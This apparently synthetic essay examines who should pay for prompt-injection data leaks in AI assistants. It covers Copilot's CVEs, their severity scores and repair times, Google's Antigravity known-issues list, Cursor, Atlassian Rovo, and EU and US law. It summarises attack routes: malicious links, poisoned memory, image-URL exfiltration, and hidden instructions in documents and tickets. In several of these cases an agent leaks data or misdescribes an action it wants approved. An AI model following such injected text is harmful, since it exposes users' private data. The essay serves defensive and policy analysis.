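A company that buys an AI assistant usually can't change its code or retrain its model, so if an injection succeeds, the company depends on the vendor to accept that the product has a flaw and fix it. Microsoft treated the Copilot leaks as vulnerabilities in its own product, while Google put similar leaks in its coding tool Antigravity on a list of known issues, which made reports of them ineligible for rewards.

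### How Microsoft handled the Copilot leaks

EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and the three ReLeak flaws all have CVE identifiers. Companies normally check a CVE record to see whether they need to install an update. Here they had nothing to install, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory on SearchLeak, says that Microsoft has already fixed the flaw and published the record only "to provide further transparency".

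Microsoft names Copilot as the affected product in these records, not the language model inside it. NVIDIA recommends this approach, which makes clear who has to make the repair. Microsoft is less consistent about the cause. It classified SearchLeak and CoSnitch as command injection, the family of flaws that David C warns against comparing with prompt injection. But it described another Copilot leak, from May 2026, as a failure to neutralise output before another component used it (reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164*, 2026). That is closer to Thacker's view that the application is at fault. Each description is a single sentence, so customers can't tell from it which control failed or whether a similar route is still open.

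The severity scores are also hard to interpret. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. Microsoft called SearchLeak "critical" on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5 (medium). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* explains that Microsoft and the database disagreed about whether the victim has to do anything.

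For a flaw that exposes a lot of data but changes nothing, and that an outsider can easily exploit over the internet, the score is

6.42 × 0.56 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U,

rounded up to one decimal place. The first part measures the harm and comes to about 3.6. The second measures how easy the attack is, and U is 0.62 if the victim has to take part or 0.85 if not. Microsoft counted the employee's click on the link, so the second part is about 2.8 and the total rounds up to 6.5. The database's analysts assumed that the attack needed no click, which makes the second part 3.9 and the total 7.5.

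Microsoft's score fits the attack better, because SearchLeak required a click. According to the change log in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), the database's analysts recorded their assessment on 8 June, a week before Varonis published the details.

Scores for other Copilot flaws are also inconsistent. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists scores of 9.3 and 7.5 for EchoLeak. Antipov reports that the score for the ReLeak flaw in the code sandbox rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review, and the other two ReLeak flaws had no public scores when Cato disclosed them. CoSnitch also needed a click, but Microsoft scored it 8.8 because it judged that an attacker could also alter data and disrupt the service.

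Companies often use CVSS scores to decide which updates to install first. Customers of a hosted service have no update to install, so knowing how long the vendor left the flaw open is more useful to them than the score.

### How long the repairs took

Of the Copilot leaks with known dates, CoSnitch took Microsoft the longest to fix. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. A link could make Copilot run an attacker's prompt as soon as the page opened. That prompt could make Copilot collect private data from connected services, such as Gmail, and send it out through its page-fetching tool. Separately, a web page that a user asked Copilot to summarise could write instructions into Copilot's long-term memory. Varonis worked out how to build the link by repeatedly asking Copilot why such an attack was impossible, until one of its answers included an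 undocumented setting.

These are the repair times for CoSnitch and the other leaks:

| Flaw | Reported to Microsoft | Repaired | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | By June 2025 | At most about five months |
| Reprompt | August 2025 | January 2026 | About five months |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About eight months |
| ReLeak: code sandbox | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28 to 50 days |
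| ReLeak: generated files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83 to 105 days |
| ReLeak: images | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87 to 109 days |

Varonis found Reprompt, an earlier one-click leak, and the dates for it come from The Next Web. The ReLeak rows give ranges because Cato sent its reports over about three weeks. Faisal lists the date of each repair.

Many security researchers give vendors 90 days before they publish. Microsoft fixed the code sandbox well within that time and the other two ReLeak flaws in about 90 days. CoSnitch took far longer, even though Microsoft reportedly made a partial fix in February. The delay is hard to excuse for the page-fetching flaw, because Thacker had described the same kind of bug and several ways to fix it a month before Varonis's report. TechRadar notes that outsiders don't know how Microsoft eventually fixed the problem.

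The memory flaw also shows that a server-side fix may not undo the harm. Varonis found that planted instructions survived a password change and stayed until the user deleted them. If an attacker used this flaw before August, Microsoft would have had to remove the planted instructions from stored memories as well as block new attacks. In its advisory, Microsoft doesn't mention removing them and tells customers they don't need to do anything. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone exploited CoSnitch.

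### Google's list of known issues

Google released its coding tool Antigravity in November 2025, and researchers reported leaks within days. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger explains that Google based Antigravity on Windsurf, another coding product, after paying about $2.4 billion for a licence. He had reported several of the same flaws to Windsurf in May 2025. He guesses that the release caught Google's security team off guard.

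Google responded by publishing a page of known issues, including data leaks and code execution through prompt injection, and said it was working on fixes. According to a forum thread reproduced by Brian Lovin, Google admitted on the page that the agent is cautious with sensitive files but "there's no enforcement". Google also showed users a disclaimer about the risks, according to PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*.

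The list affected what researchers could earn, because Google (2023) had already ruled that its AI bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, doesn't cover issues the company knows about. A researcher who found one of the listed leaks in Antigravity would get nothing. When Google relaunched the bounty in October 2025, SecurityWeek reported that eligible reports could earn up to $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data from its main products and up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data.

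A company can't reasonably pay every person who reports the same bug, and the list did warn users early, whereas Microsoft's customers heard about CoSnitch only after the fix, eight months after Varonis reported it. But the list also let Google keep promoting a tool with leaks it knew how to stop, and it gave researchers less reason to look for variants.

Google has since fixed at least part of the problem. In April 2026, CyberScoop reported that Google had patched a flaw that let an injection use Antigravity's file-creation tool to run an attacker's code. But by mid-2026 Google had not closed Antigravity's best-known leak, the image leak. Odson and Morris (2026), in *Faking the Pipeline*, got Antigravity to display an image whose address contained a secret access key. They published this in June, seven months after Rehberger had reported the same kind of leak, and observed that vendors had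 started to classify such leaks as expected behaviour.

### When different bugs look like duplicates

Thacker objects to companies treating different injection bugs as duplicates, partly because it costs researchers money. He advises researchers to name a report after what the attacker achieves, such as sending email without permission, and asks bounty platforms to train their staff to tell the bugs apart.

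One Antigravity report supports his complaint. In AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), a researcher describes an injection that exploited special tags in Antigravity's system prompt to trigger tool calls. Google replied that this was a known issue, but it pointed to the image leak, and blocking outside images would leave the tags in place.

Thacker has a financial interest in companies counting more bugs. Still, companies could settle most of these disputes by checking whether the fix for one report would also stop the attack in the other. By that test, Thacker's three email bugs would count as separate, while two web pages that use different wording to cause the same image leak would be duplicates.

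### What guidance and documentation ask of each party

OWASP gives most of the work to application developers, who should check the model's output and limit what the model can do. The UK government published a voluntary code for AI security in January 2025. The European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April, and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard divides duties among developers, who build the model or the application; system operators, who run the product; and data custodians, who control its data.

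Under ETSI's specification, developers and system operators should both make sure an AI system has only the permissions it needs in other systems. Sharing this duty makes sense because the developer decides which permissions a product can request and the customer decides which to grant. But access can stay too broad if the developer requests more than the product needs and expects customers to reduce it, while customers assume the developer requested only what was necessary.

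Model makers use their documentation to pass some of the risk to application developers. When Anthropic released a page-fetching tool for developers in September 2025, it recommended using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Willison, in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, welcomed the tool's main restriction, which stops Claude from fetching addresses it has made up. But he pointed out that the tool accepts any address in a user message, and many applications paste untrusted text into those messages. Developers can get much stronger protection by limiting the tool to a list of approved sites.

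This advice is useful, but many developers want to build what it warns against. For example, an email assistant that can look things up on the web handles both untrusted text and sensitive data. A developer who builds one despite the warning can't fairly blame the model maker for every leak. The model maker is still responsible for making its own restriction work. Anthropic accepted this when it fixed the similar tool in its Claude chatbot.

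Some application developers pass the risk on to users. In August 2025, the security company Zenity Labs showed that a malicious support ticket could make the coding tool Cursor leak a secret key. Cursor called this a known issue and advised users to review every MCP server they installed and connect only to trusted content. Willison thought this advice would be difficult to follow, because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. In the demonstration, a stranger's email to customer support automatically became a ticket in Jira, the task-tracking system that Cursor was reading. A programmer might well consider their employer's Jira a trusted source.

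### What the deploying organisation can control

The deploying organisation can decide which data to connect, which permissions to grant and whether to buy the product. After CoSnitch, Varonis advised organisations to disconnect services that Copilot doesn't need and to check whether their monitoring would detect unusual access by the assistant. It also suggested treating Copilot like an employee with wide access to sensitive information. Varonis has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells data security products, but organisations can disconnect an unused mailbox at almost no cost.

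Other controls work only if the vendor has built them properly. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes one that failed. Rovo is an AI agent for Atlassian's office products, including Jira. An administrator can switch off its web search for the whole organisation, but this setting left the tool that opens web pages available, so it did not remove outside communication from the lethal trifecta.

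PromptArmor tested Rovo with an uploaded document containing a hidden injection. When the user asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets, it used its page-opening tool to send the contents of tickets and internal documents to the attacker's server without asking for approval. A user who returned to the chat later saw only the suggested ticket changes. Rovo also displayed images from its output, which is another known way to leak data.

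PromptArmor reported the flaws to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian sent a case number and thanks but no further reply in more than two months, and PromptArmor published its findings while Rovo was still vulnerable. An administrator who had switched off web search had done what a cautious customer should. Because Rovo runs in Atlassian's cloud, the customer's own firewall would probably not have detected the request either.

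The Antigravity attack in June defeated user approval in a similar way. Odson and Morris report that Antigravity asked the user to approve a "visual debug token" without showing the command that would read the secret key or the address that would receive it. The user approved a harmless-sounding description that the model had written under the attacker's influence. Approval can protect users only if ordinary code shows them the real action and destination.

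Copilot's customers had even less control over the flaws. They couldn't correct Microsoft's Markdown filter, shorten its list of allowed image servers or isolate its code sandbox. They could have given Copilot less data, which would have reduced what a leak exposed but also made the product less useful.

### What the law requires

European law gives manufacturers the clearest duties. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must limit the ways to attack a product, reduce the effects of incidents and fix vulnerabilities without delay. They must also supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, in line with a risk assessment. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability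 in their product.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This is closer to Miessler's usage than Thacker's, because a model's tendency to follow injected instructions is a susceptibility. Regulators are unlikely to ban every product with such a model, since the Act takes risk into account. A manufacturer would find it much harder to defend leaving open a leak that it had put on a public list and knew how to close.

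The Act applies to installed programs such as Antigravity and to the remote services they need, but mostly not to services that people use only through a website. The same assistant could therefore be covered when it comes with a desktop app but not when a customer opens it in a browser.

Article 15 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has a more specific rule for high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants. They must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use or output by exploiting vulnerabilities, including with inputs designed to make the model err. The NCSC's example of a CV with hidden instructions fits this description well. A general email assistant would not usually count as high-risk. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them to December 2027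 at the latest. Makers of the most capable models have had separate cybersecurity duties since August 2025, but these mainly concern protecting the model from theft and tampering.

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers compensation for damage caused by defective products, explicitly including software and AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't reduce its liability by showing that an attacker contributed to the damage. A model maker can also be liable if its model is a defective component of someone else's product.

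But the Directive lets only individuals claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. If an injection made an agent delete someone's family photographs, the owner might have a claim. A company whose contracts leaked through an image would instead have to rely on its agreement with the vendor, which may well limit what the vendor has to pay.

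Data protection law covers leaks of personal information. In the UK and the EU, an organisation that decides how to use personal data must protect it properly, and so must a supplier that processes the data on its behalf. In March 2025, the UK regulator fined the software supplier Advanced £3.07 million after hackers stole health data through an account without adequate login protection. The case didn't involve AI, but it shows that a regulator can penalise a supplier directly, not only the supplier's customers.

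The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices. A practice is unfair only if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed that the Commission could use this power against the hotel company Wyndham for poor data security. That case also predates prompt injection, but the test would fit a data leak through a hidden image, because users have no reasonable way to avoid it.

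### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The test in US law resembles the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's economic argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often make whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. If the law makes someone who can't prevent the accident pay instead, the accidents continue.

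Suppose an assistant has 5,000 business customers, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $10,000 through an image leak. The expected annual loss is $100 per customer and $500,000 in total. If the vendor could close the leak for $20,000, it should do so. But no single customer would spend $20,000 to avoid a $100 loss, even if it could change the vendor's code. These figures are invented, but any hosted product with many customers has the same imbalance.

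But if the vendor had to pay for every loss, customers might connect sensitive data carelessly. The argument therefore works best when applied to each precaution separately, and the result depends on the kind of harm.

The application developer should be responsible for image leaks, because it controls the page and the necessary safeguards cost little compared with the possible losses. Microsoft took this responsibility for the Copilot leaks, although its repairs were sometimes slow. Google's disclaimer for Antigravity instead left the risk with users, who could do little except stop using the tool.

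Responsibility for tool misuse has to be divided. The application developer can most easily check the addresses that a tool opens, show users the real action they are approving and make sure that settings work. The deploying organisation knows best whether an agent needs access to its payroll system. If it connects that system for no good reason and an injection then exposes salaries, it should bear part of the loss. In the Rovo case, Atlassian is responsible because the customer had switched off web search and had no practical way to discover that the page-opening tool was still active. A model maker that supplies a tool is likewise responsible for making the tool's restrictions work.

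Responsibility for wrong answers is harder to assign because nobody has a cheap, reliable fix. The model maker can spread the cost of better training over every product that uses the model, which an application developer can't do. But the deploying organisation decides how much depends on each answer. It can, for example, require a second source before making a payment.

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave the customer false information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. No attacker was involved, but the same reasoning could make the deploying organisation responsible when a customer relies on an answer that an injection has falsified. Air Canada chose to have a chatbot answer customers on its behalf, and it could check the answers against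 its refund policy more easily than each traveller could.

This division of responsibility is fair only if the deploying organisation can find out how often the model is likely to fail. The model maker can measure this more cheaply than its customers can, so it should publish success rates for repeated, adaptive attacks, including attacks whose only effect is a false answer. The deploying organisation could then judge whether having a person check each answer would cost more than the mistakes this would prevent.
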